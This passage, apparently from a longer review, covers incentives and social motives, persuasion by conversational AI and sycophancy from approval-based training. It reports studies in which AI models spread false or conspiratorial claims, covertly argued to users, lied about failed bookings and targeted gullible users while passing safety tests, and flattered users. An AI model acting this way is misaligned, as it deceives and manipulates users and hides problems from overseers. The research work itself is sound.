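In about three in ten of the studies, incentives strengthened social motives instead. Colombian villagers played a game about a shared resource like the ones they depended on. They took 44% less than selfish players would have when there was no fine, and 55% less when there was a small fine for taking too much. The fine seems to have reminded them of what they owed each other. In a Swiss experiment, mild penalties had little effect when the experimenter imposed them, but worked much better when the players had voted for them.

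The meaning of a payment can matter as much as its size. When Swedish researchers offered people money to become blood donors, the share of women willing to do so fell from 52% to 30%, while men's willingness didn't change. The drop disappeared when people were allowed to give the money to charity.

None of this shows how common crowding out is in ordinary life. The experiments involved sharing and cooperation, where people have generous motives that an incentive could weaken. Bowles and Polanía-Reyes note that the results reveal little about shopping or cleaning hotel rooms.

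### Whether institutions change people or attract them

People who work or study in the same institution may share values because they already held them when they chose it. Random assignment rules out this explanation in the day-care study, but self-selection is a serious problem for studies of professions and universities, because people choose which ones to join.

The standard test uses economics students, whose textbooks are full of models of people who care only about their own gain. In *Does Studying Economics Inhibit Cooperation?*, Frank, Gilovich and Regan (1993) asked whether learning these models makes students more selfish. Economics students tend to behave more selfishly than others, but selfish people might also be more likely to choose economics.

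Girardi, Mamunuru and colleagues (2024), in *Does studying economics make you selfish?*, separated these possibilities using difference-in-differences, the method from the study of Chinese textbooks. As Girardi explains in *Does studying economics make you selfish and conservative?* (2024), 207 American students, some taking intermediate microeconomics and the others nutrition, played games for real money at the start and end of a semester. The economics students began slightly less generous and much more favourable to markets, but the course had no discernible effect on how selfish they were.

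One semester may be too short. Sundemo and Löfgren (2025), in *Do business and economics studies erode prosocial values?*, used the same method with more than 900 students from three successive intakes of a business and economics degree. These students became less willing to help others at their own expense, relative to comparable students elsewhere, and the younger ones changed more. This is the strongest recent evidence that the education itself matters, because the study follows a larger group through a degree programme. The finding still depends on the assumption that both groups would otherwise have changed in the same way, which might be false if people who choose business were already becoming more focused on money.

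Both explanations can be true at once. *Do Fields of Study Shape Social Preferences?* (Petersen, Sonnabend and Weibler, 2025) compared first-term and final-term students of business and social work, and found signs of both selection and education in the business programme. But the first-term and final-term students were different people, so some of the difference could come from who dropped out. A survey of over 500 students by Espín and co-authors suggests that studying economics changed students' beliefs about other people more than their own values. Economics students were already more self-interested in their first year, but only the senior ones were more likely to expect selfishness from others.

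Selection is also a problem in studies of pay at work, since firms that pay by results may attract more competitive people. Bowles and Polanía-Reyes describe an experiment that tried to avoid this by studying Swiss and American bicycle messengers, a group in which such self-selection was unlikely. The messengers played a game in which one player could cooperate and the other could then return the favour or take advantage. Messengers whose employers paid them by performance were 12 to 15% more likely to take advantage. The game was unrelated to delivering parcels, so if performance pay caused this difference, its effect had spread beyond their work.

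## Persuasion by conversational AI

Unlike rankings and fines, which can change what people do without arguing for anything, a chatbot can argue and answer whatever objections a person raises. Most recent chatbots are large language models, programs that learn to write by training on huge amounts of text. Researchers have found that a conversation with one can change people's opinions a good deal. However, few people have such conversations unless someone arranges them.

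### Chatbots against champion debaters

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, ran four experiments with 18,978 text conversations and 6,923 people to persuade. In the first three, each participant rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it with a person or an AI model, and rated it again. The typical conversation lasted 14 minutes, and participants weren't told whether their partner was a person or an AI. A control group instead chatted with an AI model about something non-political. A persuader's effect is the difference, in points, between the final ratings of the people they talked to and those of the control group.

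The human persuaders ranged from ordinary online workers to experts. Some were the top performers in a tournament of 1,154 online workers. All the debaters had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the topics, were paid to research them for about eight hours and could win up to £1,000. The canvassers came from a British fundraising firm and had typically held about 10,000 conversations in their careers.

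| Human persuaders | Their effect (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 132 ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 top performers from the tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| 56 elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 43 of the same debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

Among people who initially opposed a proposal, 48% supported it after talking to an AI model, compared with 24 to 34% after talking to a person. The researchers found no individual persuader who reliably did better than the AI models.

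The debaters' coaching consisted of eight hours with a tool that let them talk to the AI that had beaten them. The tool also showed how far each of their own conversations had moved people, and what the AI would have written at any point. Afterwards they made about 50% more factual claims per conversation, but their persuasive effect rose by only about one point, which could be chance.

The gap between the AI models and the coached debaters closed when the researchers held the models to roughly human length and speed. The difference was then 0.0 points, with a margin of error of about 1.7. Without those limits, the models' messages averaged 294 words and began within a second, while the debaters' messages averaged 54 words and took about 95 seconds to write.

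The fourth experiment measured behaviour. Canvassers from the same firm, which had raised money for Save the Children for seven years, competed with an AI model to raise more. After the conversation, participants could donate any part of a £1 bonus. Compared with the control group, the canvassers increased donations by 6.6 pence per person and the AI by 21.3 pence. The money was real, but people may give away a pound they have just received more readily than their own savings.

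All these conversations took place in text between strangers, and nobody could paste in prepared material. Human persuaders might do better face to face, or with someone who already trusts them.

### Quantity of information and personal tailoring

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) found that adapting arguments to each person, which many people have feared, made AI only slightly more persuasive. The study tested 19 AI models on 707 political issues with 76,977 British adults. Some models received the participant's initial opinion and reasons for it, and some also used details such as age, gender and party. This information added 0.43 points to the models' effect on average, and never more than one point.

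The models' instructions made more difference. Models told only to be as persuasive as possible moved people by 8.3 points, and models told to provide facts and evidence moved them by 10.6. Moral reframing, which presents a policy in terms of the listener's own moral values, was less persuasive than the basic instruction. Deep canvassing, in which the persuader listens without judging and invites people to reflect on their own experience, was also less persuasive.

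Each additional factual claim in a conversation was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. The number of claims also predicted persuasion in the 2026 experiments, where AI models made about 37 claims per conversation at full speed and about 12 when slowed down. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in how persuasive the groups were. After adjusting for the number of claims, Hackenburg and colleagues found no clear difference in persuasiveness between AI and people.

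It isn't clear why making more claims is more persuasive. Each claim might add a little, a longer list might be more likely to include the one argument that matters to a person, or people might take a long list as a sign of a strong case. The slowed-down models also wrote shorter messages and replied later, so that test doesn't isolate the effect of the number of claims.

A model's claims don't have to be true to persuade people. In the 2025 experiments, one version of OpenAI's GPT-4o made accurate claims 78% of the time under other instructions but only 62% when told to provide information. When Hackenburg and colleagues told a model to invent evidence, it became no more persuasive, so the falsehoods may be a by-product of making so many claims. Participants were also poor at spotting falsehoods. In the 2026 experiments, the share of a partner's claims that were false was almost unrelated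 to whether people thought the partner had made things up (a correlation of 0.05).

Researchers have separately studied whether AI models need to understand the people they persuade. Theory of mind is psychologists' term for the ability to explain people's behaviour by what they know, believe and want. In *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind*, Moore, Cooper and colleagues (2026) tested this ability with a game in which a persuader tries to get a target to choose one of three policy proposals. The target knows only some of the facts about the proposals. To win, the persuader has to reveal two particular facts and hold back others that would make a rival proposal more attractive.

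In one version, the target was a simple program that answered questions truthfully but offered no other information. When persuaders could see the program's information and preferences, OpenAI's o3 model won 65% of games and people won 22%. When they had to ask for this information, o3 won 6% and people won 29%. The model tended to present many facts without first finding out which ones mattered.

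This approach worked much better on human targets acting on their own values. When persuaders couldn't see those values, o3 won 43% of games and people won 37%, a difference that could be due to chance. Compared with human persuaders, o3 asked about half as many questions about the target's knowledge and values and revealed about twice as many facts. It could evidently persuade people without learning much about them.

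Tailoring may still help, however. When persuaders could see the targets' survey answers, o3 won 94% of games and people won 54%. Those answers described what the target wanted from the policies under discussion, which is more useful than knowing their age or party. But the 94% comes from only 18 games, and the evidence that seeing the answers helped o3 depended on which games Moore and colleagues excluded.

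Knowing personal details about readers doesn't guarantee that an AI will persuade them. Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues (2026), in *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion*, had GPT-4 write texts on ten political issues for individual readers, based on their profiles. These texts changed opinions no more than neutral texts did. Readers couldn't reply, so the experiment is weak evidence about tailoring in conversation.

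### Whether the truth has an advantage

If people can't tell true claims from false ones during a conversation, a chatbot might spread false beliefs as easily as it corrects them. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 3,996 Americans. Each named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rated their belief in it from 0 to 100. An AI model then argued for or against the theory. The researchers' automated fact-checks rated about nine in ten of the theories false.

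| Model | Change in belief after arguing for the theory | Change after arguing against it | False claims when arguing for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with safeguards removed | +13.6 | −12.1 | 26.5% |
| Ordinary GPT-4o | +11.9 | −12.9 | 22.8% |
| GPT-4o told to use only accurate arguments | +4.6 | −11.0 | 5.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | −17.1 | 40.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | −25.3 | 88.6% |
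| Grok 4 | +20.9 | −18.5 | 82.1% |

Without an instruction to be accurate, GPT-4o increased people's belief in the theories about as much as it decreased it. OpenAI's ordinary safeguards made little difference. People in the first experiment also thought the model gave stronger arguments and more new information when it promoted a theory. They found it more collaborative too, perhaps because it agreed with something they already half believed.

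Instructing the model to use only accurate arguments cut the effect of promoting a theory by roughly two-thirds, but hardly changed the effect of arguing against one. Promotion became less effective partly because the model sometimes ended up arguing against the theory it was supposed to promote. Even without this instruction, GPT-5.2 usually argued against theories it was told to promote, and belief fell by 14 points. Developers can therefore make models more persuasive when they argue for true claims than for false ones, but three of the four newer models lacked such a safeguard.

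Accurate arguments can still mislead, as the ham leaflet did by listing vitamins without mentioning cancer. The remaining 4.6-point increase came mostly from true statements, which the model could select and arrange to suggest a false conclusion.

Truth had some advantages even without the instruction. In the first experiment, 16% of people moved at least 40 points when the model argued against a theory, compared with 7% when it argued for one. When a second conversation rebutted the false claims, belief fell by 19 points, to about 6 points below where it had started. But the correction came immediately, so Costello and colleagues couldn't measure how long an uncorrected belief would last.

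The advantage was clearest in what people were willing to post. Participants in the last experiment wrote a mock social media post about the theory and rated how likely they would be to share it. After a model argued against a theory, the proportion who would post in support of it fell by 24 percentage points, and the proportion who would post against it rose by 22. When Claude or Grok argued for a theory, the proportion who would post in support rose by only about 9 points, which could be due to chance.

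These results count against the strongest version of Mercier's claim that people are hard to fool, since many participants accepted invented evidence from a machine. But they fit a weaker version, because the participants had chosen theories they were already unsure about and became more cautious when their reputation was at stake.

### How long the effects last

In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues surveyed their participants again. Most of the 2,782 people who re-rated the policies had held their conversation about ten months earlier. The AI models' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.4 to 3.3. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to an undetectable 0.4. The effect on donations was also no longer detectable, for either the AI or the canvassers, when participants in that experiment received another £1 about four and a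 half months later.

The 2025 experiments had a shorter follow-up, and more of the effect remained. One month after a conversation with GPT-4o, 36% to 42% of the initial effect persisted. The models and issues differed between studies, but together the results suggest that most of the effect fades over several months.

The 1.9-point effect that remained after ten months is unlikely to be politeness, because few people would still be trying to please a researcher by then. It is also notable for a 14-minute text conversation. Someone who talks to a chatbot every day could hear new arguments before the effect of the old ones faded, but these experiments don't show whether the effects of repeated conversations add up.

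### Eight weeks of covert argument

People in these experiments had agreed to a conversation and were paid for it. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) studied people who were using a chatbot for their own purposes. It tested how far a company could shift its users' opinions by secretly changing the chatbot's instructions.

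They built a chatbot with web search, voice and other features of commercial assistants, and recruited registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota. Participants used it for four weeks to get accustomed to it. In August 2026, the researchers randomly assigned 3,160 of them to three groups:

- For 1,422 people, the chatbot had a hidden instruction to argue against their existing view of universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone with no conditions attached.
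- Another 1,106 people used the same chatbot without the instruction.
- The remaining 632 also used the ordinary chatbot, but the final survey included one conversation in which a chatbot openly challenged their view of basic income.

The chatbot's hidden instruction was to raise basic income only where it fitted naturally, at most once per conversation, and to argue in one or two sentences. Someone asking about job losses from automation might read that basic income is one proposed response, followed by an argument for or against it. The researchers chose this issue because few Americans have firm opinions about it and it comes up easily in conversations about work and money. Participants could talk to the chatbot about anything they liked, and earned $4 for each week in which they had at least ten conversations.

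After five weeks, only a third of the covert group had encountered the subject of basic income, though the researchers had expected nearly everyone to. They then added an economics story to the daily news digest and suggested economic topics on the home page for all three groups. By the end of eight weeks of paid use, 60% of the covert group had had at least one conversation that mentioned basic income.

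| Outcome | Eight weeks of covert argument | One open conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Shift towards the side the chatbot argued | 0.034 SD | 0.36 SD |
| The same shift on a five-point scale | 0.05 points | 0.49 points |
| Change in support for $1,500 a month, treated as a yes-or-no vote | 1 percentage point | 21 percentage points |

If opinions follow a bell curve, the covert arguments moved the average person from the 50th percentile to about the 51st, and the open conversation moved them to about the 64th. The covert effect is barely distinguishable from zero, and the one-point change in the hypothetical vote isn't distinguishable from zero. The effect showed no sign of building up in surveys during the eight weeks. Switching on X's ranked feed had a larger effect on opinions than the covert arguments did, 0.12 SD over about the same period, although the two experiments measured different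 opinions.

Limited exposure to the chatbot's arguments explains only part of the difference between the covert and open conversations. Assignment to the covert group raised the share of people who heard the chatbot argue its assigned side by 51 percentage points. Dividing the group's effect of 0.034 SD by 0.51 gives an effect of about 0.07 SD on the people who heard the arguments because of their assignment, which is still only a fifth of the open conversation's effect. People whose earlier conversations suggested more opportunities to raise the subject heard more arguments, but their opinions did not change more.

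The covert arguments were also very short. In a typical covert conversation, the sentences that named basic income totaled 54 words, compared with 212 in a typical open one. If persuasion depends on the quantity of information, such brief mentions should have little effect.

Timing also affects the comparison. The researchers measured the open conversation's effect as soon as it ended, while some people in the covert group had last heard an argument weeks earlier. Among people who had an opening for the subject in the 24 hours before the survey, the covert effect was 0.099 SD. This comparison is rough because people's own behaviour determined who had an opening, but it suggests that measuring the open conversation's effect later would have shown a smaller gap between the two methods. Velez and colleagues had planned another survey four weeks later but cancelled it because the covert effect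 was so small, so nobody knows how long either effect lasted.

A side experiment on another subject helps explain the result. During the first four weeks, the researchers paid participants to discuss social media with the chatbot. They instructed it to favour a positive view with a random half of the participants and a balanced view with the rest. The positive version shifted opinions by 0.168 standard deviations, and 0.101 remained three weeks later. A slanted chatbot can have a moderate effect that lasts for weeks, provided people discuss the subject with it.

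Some users noticed the covert arguments. Compared with the control group, users exposed to them rated the chatbot as slightly more biased (0.12 SD) and more intent on persuading them (0.13 SD), and were slightly less willing to recommend it or keep using it (0.11 SD each). They didn't use it noticeably less during the experiment. A company that argued more often or more forcefully might persuade more people, but its efforts would be easier to detect.

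Some features of the experiment probably made persuasion easier than usual. Opinions on a low-profile issue are easier to change than opinions on abortion or a presidential candidate, and the payments and suggested topics gave the chatbot more opportunities to persuade. Other features made it harder. The chatbot argued only in passing, the researchers hadn't trained it specifically to persuade, and participants knew they were in a study and might see persuasive material. The result therefore applies to a cautious attempt to change users' minds on one issue, and a company willing to slant many answers might achieve more.

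### The 2026 midterm elections

American campaigns used AI widely in the 2026 midterm elections, but Tadepalli argues in *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (2026) that it accomplished very little. His evidence covers both advertisements and conversations, which should be considered separately.

He reports that campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements, about 90% of it by Republicans, who then lost heavily. An earlier count in Wesleyan Media Project's *Majority of Ads and Spending Are Pro-Republican* (2026) supports the general picture. By 4 September it had found at least 164 advertisements made or enhanced with AI, costing just under $80 million, which it described as an undercount. But voters can't have a conversation with an advertisement, even one made with AI, so this spending is weak evidence about conversational AI.

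Tadepalli adds that polls underestimated Democrats by about four points in key races, whereas effective AI persuasion should have produced a late swing towards Republicans. This is weak evidence, because polls can be wrong for many reasons and an error of that size could easily hide a small effect.

Campaign chatbots are more relevant. Deseret News (2026) describes one from a company called Convos, which trains a chatbot on a candidate's website, past remarks and talking points, then texts voters in the hope of starting a conversation. Most voters don't reply:

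- Tadepalli cites one campaign in which 1.7% of targeted voters responded.
- In the 2026 Wisconsin Supreme Court race, a group supporting one candidate texted more than 1.1 million people and heard back from just over 10,000, according to Wisconsin Public Radio. That is about 0.9%.
- A partner at another texting firm gives a higher figure, 5 to 10%, in WNYC's *Some are raising ethical concerns about political text messages using AI*. But he also says that 2.5 million texts led to 20,000 to 30,000 conversations, or about one for every hundred texts.

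Suppose that 1.7% of the voters texted reply, and that each reply leads to a conversation as persuasive as those in the British experiments, which moved people by about 13 points on a 100-point scale. The average change among everyone texted would be 0.017 × 13, or about 0.2 points, and most of that would probably fade within months. This estimate is generous, since the texting firm says that only 10 to 20% of people who reply exchange ten or more texts.

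Tadepalli concludes that success in experiments doesn't carry over to the real world. His evidence supports only the narrower conclusion that campaigns struggled to get people to talk to their chatbots. It doesn't show that the conversations failed to persuade the people who had them.

Voters can also start the conversation themselves. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that people used chatbots as researchers and alternatives to voter guides. One woman, torn over a mayoral primary, asked Claude how to help stop a candidate she opposed, and it told her to vote for the incumbent. Such requests are rare. Velez and colleagues cite figures from Anthropic, Claude's developer, in which about 0.5% of American conversations with Claude in one week of September 2026 concerned elections or voting, and about 0.01% asked for a voting recommendation. But hundreds of millions of people use chatbots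 every week, so even a tiny share can be many conversations. The people who ask also want an answer, unlike most people who receive a campaign's text.

### Opinions, beliefs and values

Nearly all these experiments measured an opinion on a single policy or a belief about a fact. The donation experiment measured behaviour, but people who gave more of their £1 may have cared about children all along and just learned what a small donation could do. The model had been told to provide that kind of information. One of the three questions in the basic income survey comes closer to measuring a value, since it asked if every citizen should be guaranteed enough to live on, whether or not they work. But people could change their answer because they had learned about the policy's likely effects.

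The way these chatbots persuade also suggests that they mostly change beliefs. As with Ana and the cancer finding, a change that rests on factual claims should reverse if the claims turn out to be false. The conspiracy experiments roughly fit this pattern, since belief fell below its starting point after a correction. But a persuasive chatbot also delivered the correction, so the fall doesn't prove that the original change rested only on the false claims.

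In one experiment, moral reframing, the method that appeals most directly to people's values, was less persuasive than simply instructing the chatbot to be persuasive. But the experiment measured how much people's opinions on a policy changed. It didn't test whether a chatbot could give someone a new moral concern, or how long that would take.

The game with three proposals offers a rare hint that a chatbot can affect what people care about. When human targets acted on their own values, o3 won 66% of all games. Given the same information, targets who kept to the values they reported in the survey would have chosen o3's proposal in only 12% of games. Moore and colleagues think the model may have changed how much people cared about different outcomes. In one conversation about AI policy, for example, it argued that tight safety controls often hide problems. But the survey may have measured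 people's values badly, and some targets may have reasoned poorly. The researchers also observed only choices in the game, so they don't know whether any change in values lasted even until the next day.

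## AI assistants trained to please

Researchers told the chatbots in these experiments to try to change people's minds. An assistant can also influence its users without being told to, if its training rewards replies that people approve of. Such training often leads to sycophancy, a tendency to agree with users or flatter them at the expense of accuracy or good advice.

### How approval turns into flattery

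Suppose Ana walks out of a family lunch after an argument about meat, then asks an assistant whether she was wrong. Its answer depends partly on how people rated earlier answers to other questions. The standard method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, works roughly like this:

1. A language model writes several replies to the same message.
2. People choose the reply they prefer.
3. A second program, called a preference model, learns to predict these choices, so it can score any reply.
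4. The language model writes many more replies, and training adjusts it to make high-scoring ones more likely.

An assistant might tell Ana that she stood up for herself, or it might ask how her grandmother felt. If 55% of raters prefer the reassuring reply, the preference model will score reassurance slightly higher. Training then pushes the assistant towards the higher score every time, so it may end up reassuring nearly everyone.

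Companies now train on other signals too, such as text generated from written principles, but *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) notes that human feedback is still central. Some of it comes from users, who click a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button. The company gets these ratings for free, but unlike a paid rater reading her question, Ana has a stake in hearing that she was right. The model also has more information about Ana than about a paid rater, so it could learn to exploit her particular weaknesses.

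### What models learned from simulated users

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) gave an early demonstration in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They started with a small model that already had safety training and behaved well in nearly all their tests. Other language models played the users and rated its replies. The researchers trained the model on these ratings, then repeated the process with new ratings until the ratings stopped rising.

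| Setting | What earned good ratings | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy-style conversation | Support for a harmful wish, such as taking drugs | To encourage the wish and leave out the dangers |
| Booking a trip with a faulty tool | Apparent success, since users couldn't see the error | To say the booking had worked, or to talk users out of travelling |
| Advice on a risky choice | A good experience after making the choice | To play down the harm so that more users went ahead |
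| Political questions | Agreement | To agree strongly with even extreme views |

In the therapy and political settings, the model mostly confirmed what users already wanted or believed. In the advice setting, users were undecided, and the model got more reward by changing what they did. This is the influence incentive from the models of Bob and the conspiracy theories. Williams and colleagues admit, however, that the advice setting was unrealistic.

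Most people probably wouldn't thank a therapist for recommending drugs, so the researchers made most of the therapy users independent-minded and left a minority gullible. Even when only 2% were gullible, the model learned to identify them from their background information and encourage their harmful wishes, while giving everyone else sound advice. This was the best way to please both groups, and it made the problem hard to find, because someone checking a random sample of conversations would see mostly good behaviour.

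The remedies worked poorly. Adding ordinary safety examples, which made up as much as three-quarters of the training data, did little to reduce the harmful behaviour but made the model look better on standard safety tests. Using another AI model to remove harmful conversations from the training data helped in some settings. With this filtering, the model in the booking setting stopped lying about bookings but learned to discourage people from making them, which is harder to spot.

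Williams and colleagues ran their experiments without real users, in settings where they expected trouble. The results show what this kind of training can produce, but not how often it does.

A later experiment found that training a model to please a minority of users can also change how it treats everyone else. In *Lowering the Bar for Everyone*, Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026) trained a model on the emotional reactions of simulated users, some of whom privately wanted to hear that they had done nothing wrong. The researchers varied the share of these validation-seekers from 0 to 50%, then tested the model on 1,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and readers vote on whether the poster was at fault.

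Before training, the model cleared 34% of the posters whom readers had blamed, meaning it told them they weren't in the wrong and named no fault of theirs. Training without validation-seekers hardly changed this figure, but each increase of ten percentage points in the share of validation-seekers raised it by three to four points. The model could still tell blameworthy posters from innocent ones as well as before, but it cleared more of both.

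Asking the model for honesty barely helped. The share of blameworthy posters it said were not at fault rose by 11 points among those who asked to be told if they were wrong, and by 13 points among those who didn't ask.

When Zhang and colleagues gave the model each user's goal during training, the targeting that Williams and colleagues had found came back. The model cleared at least 96% of the people who said they wanted validation, whether or not they were at fault, and became stricter with others. A model may therefore flatter everybody a little more unless it can identify who wants flattery, in which case it may flatter only them.

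### The update that OpenAI withdrew

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the updated model validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively.

The update combined several changes, including better use of memory and fresher data. One change added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as another reward signal in training. In an early assessment, OpenAI said that the changes together had weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check, and that users' ratings had probably amplified the shift. It also reported that memory sometimes made sycophancy worse. This is plausible given the simulations, since memory gives a model more information about what each user wants to hear.

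Before the release, OpenAI's automated tests of the update looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new model seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but none specifically reported sycophancy, and the company's release checks didn't test for it. OpenAI decided to trust the users' reactions, and finished releasing the update on Friday 25 April. By Sunday the company could see that something was wrong, and it changed the model's standing instructions that night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

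In an earlier statement quoted by Willison (2025), OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". *CharacterFlywheel* (2026) reports a similar problem with users' ratings of a public chatbot. People tend to click thumbs-up when they and the chatbot are exchanging thanks and good wishes at the end of a conversation, so a model that predicts these clicks learns to favour flattery. They also rarely give a thumbs-up to a clarifying question, even when it leads to a better answer. The chatbot's developers stopped training directly on predicted approval and used it only as one score among several when choosing examples.

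OpenAI's account shows that a company can train a sycophantic model by accident and that users' approval can help the model pass the final checks. It doesn't include any measurement of how the update affected users.

### Confirming what people already think

An assistant trained only to get good ratings could make Ana surer of the values she has, or move her towards different ones. It could also do neither, but leave her with less practice at working out what she cares about.

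The best evidence on confirmation comes from *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026). The 11 AI models it tested endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. The models also endorsed the poster in 51% of cases where readers of the same Reddit forum had agreed that the poster was in the wrong. Newer assistants may do better, and Anthropic reports that sycophancy has declined across successive versions of its models.

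The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 Americans. In the most realistic one, 800 people each recalled a conflict from their own lives and discussed it with an AI model for eight rounds. The model endorsed what a randomly chosen half of them had done and disapproved of what the others had done.

| Outcome, on a scale from 1 to 7 | Difference with the sycophantic model |
|---|---|
| Belief that they were in the right | +1.04 (25% higher) |
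| Willingness to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship | −0.49 (10% lower) |
| Likelihood of using the model again for similar questions | +0.61 (13% higher) |

The effects on people's judgement of themselves were larger in the other two experiments, where participants imagined being in someone else's conflict. Neither telling them that the advice came from a person instead of an AI system nor making it sound warmer changed this judgement. When participants wrote messages to the other person in the conflict, 50% of those given sycophantic advice apologised or admitted fault, compared with 75% of those given critical advice.

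These comparisons don't show how much of the difference came from flattery, because Cheng and colleagues had no neutral group. They left one out because people tended to read neutral replies as approval. The sycophantic model may have made people more stubborn, or may have left them unchanged while the critical model persuaded others to apologise. In either case, people who wanted an outside opinion didn't hear one that might have changed their minds. The sycophantic replies were also less likely to mention the other person's point of view.

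The researchers also did not measure values. Someone who thinks an argument was her sister's fault may care as much about fairness and family as she did before. The change was in how people applied such values to themselves. If this happened repeatedly for years, it could matter a good deal, because feeling guilty about their own conduct is one way people revise what they care about. But each participant had only one conversation with the model, and the researchers asked about intentions straight afterwards.

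### Shifting opinions through suggested text

Writing assistants offer better evidence that people can move towards a view they didn't start with. In a 2023 study, Maurice Jakesch and colleagues asked 1,506 people to write a post on whether social media is good for society. The researchers gave some people an assistant that suggested how to continue their sentences and was set to favour one side. Its suggestions affected the opinions people expressed in their posts and in a survey afterwards.

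Sterling Williams-Ceci and colleagues extended this to several political and social issues in two experiments with 2,582 people. Participants' attitudes again moved towards the assistant's position, and most didn't notice that the suggestions were slanted. Neither warning them about the bias beforehand nor telling them about it afterwards reduced the effect. Suggestions that appeared as people wrote influenced them more than reading similar arguments did.

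The last result fits the finding of Vaidis and colleagues that students moved slightly towards a tuition increase after writing arguments for it. If Ana accepts a suggested sentence about the benefits of livestock farming, she becomes at least partly its author and may think of more reasons to support what it says.

In both studies, the researchers chose the assistant's slant. The results therefore show how a biased assistant could shift opinions without arguing with anyone, but not that training on approval produces such a bias. An assistant trained to please would more likely suggest what each writer already thinks, unless it can't tell what that is. Both studies also measured attitudes rather than values, and only soon after the writing task.

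### Leaving the judgement to the assistant

People can also ask an assistant to make moral judgements for them. Sharma and colleagues, most of whom worked at Anthropic or with its data, looked for this in 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. They used AI models to read the conversations to protect users' privacy. One model removed plainly irrelevant conversations, such as requests for technical help, and a stronger one rated the rest on a four-level scale from none to severe.

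| Level | What the user does | Share of conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Mild | Occasionally asks for Claude's opinion on values, but keeps the decision | About 1 in 70 |
| Moderate | Regularly treats Claude as the judge of right and wrong | About 1 in 210 |
| Severe | Systematically leaves moral judgement to Claude | About 1 in 2,100 |

At this rate, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have nearly 50,000 severe cases daily. The numbers are approximate. More than 95% of the AI ratings fell within one level of a human's rating, but that is a loose standard of agreement on a scale with only four levels.

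In many of these conversations, users asked whether a partner was manipulative or whether they themselves had handled a quarrel correctly, sometimes dozens of times. Claude called partners "toxic" or "narcissistic" and told users to leave them, without asking what the users wanted from a relationship. Users nearly always sought these verdicts and rarely disputed them. Anthropic therefore describes users as voluntarily giving up their judgement, and Claude as going along with it.

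A user can give up a judgement without losing a value. Sharma and colleagues measured only the potential for harm, and in the main sample they found no conversation in which a user had clearly come to make judgements at odds with their own values. But their method could detect such a change only if the user recognised it and said so before the conversation ended. It would miss someone who had gradually adopted Claude's view of marriage without noticing.

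Training on approval could encourage this kind of dependence. In a separate set of conversations that users had chosen to rate, those with moderate or severe potential for harm got a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average. Sharma and colleagues also tested a preference model that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies. They used it to pick the best of up to 32 replies to each of 360 prompts designed to invite the assistant to take over. This barely changed the share of replies that took over. Training with an ordinary preference model like this one thus seems less risky than training on raw user approval, but it doesn't protect people either.

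In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) used questions about science, logic and probability to test whether people could learn when to stop relying on an assistant. Students discussed four questions with an AI adviser that argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never. On a fifth question, the adviser always disagreed with them.

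| Adviser's record | Persuaded, if told the right answers along the way | Persuaded, if not told |
|---|---|---|
| Always right | 95% | 90% |
| Right half the time | 80% | 88% |
| Always wrong | 61% | 89% |

The students had little confidence in their answers to these questions. In a third experiment, the adviser argued against the correct answer each student had been most confident in. Without feedback, an adviser that had always been wrong persuaded 48% of students and one that had always been right persuaded 38%, a difference that could be due to chance. With feedback, the adviser that had always been wrong persuaded 21% and the one that had always been right persuaded 67%. Across the experiments, flattering the other person was the tactic most closely associated with successful persuasion.

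Jones and colleagues instructed the AI to argue for assigned answers, and the questions were factual. Still, their results are worrying for moral advice, because nobody will show Ana the correct answer after she asks whether to forgive her father. She may see how things turn out, but she won't know how they would have gone if she had acted differently.

None of these studies tested people's moral reasoning before and after months of use, so it remains unclear whether relying on an assistant makes people less able or willing to form their own values. Asking for advice is an ordinary part of forming values, and a good adviser can help people notice what they care about. The risk is greater if the assistant delivers a verdict and the user accepts it without thinking further. A fair test would randomly assign people to an assistant that offers verdicts or one that asks questions, then see how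 each group handles a new dilemma alone.

### Companion chatbots

Some people treat a chatbot as a friend, therapist or romantic partner, which could give its opinions more weight. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns that AI systems could gain influence if users become more attached to them. In about 1 in 1,200 of the Claude conversations, users showed severe attachment, such as saying they no longer knew who they were without the assistant. More attached users were more likely to let the assistant make decisions for them or to accept distorted beliefs, though lonely or distressed people might do these things for reasons other than attachment.

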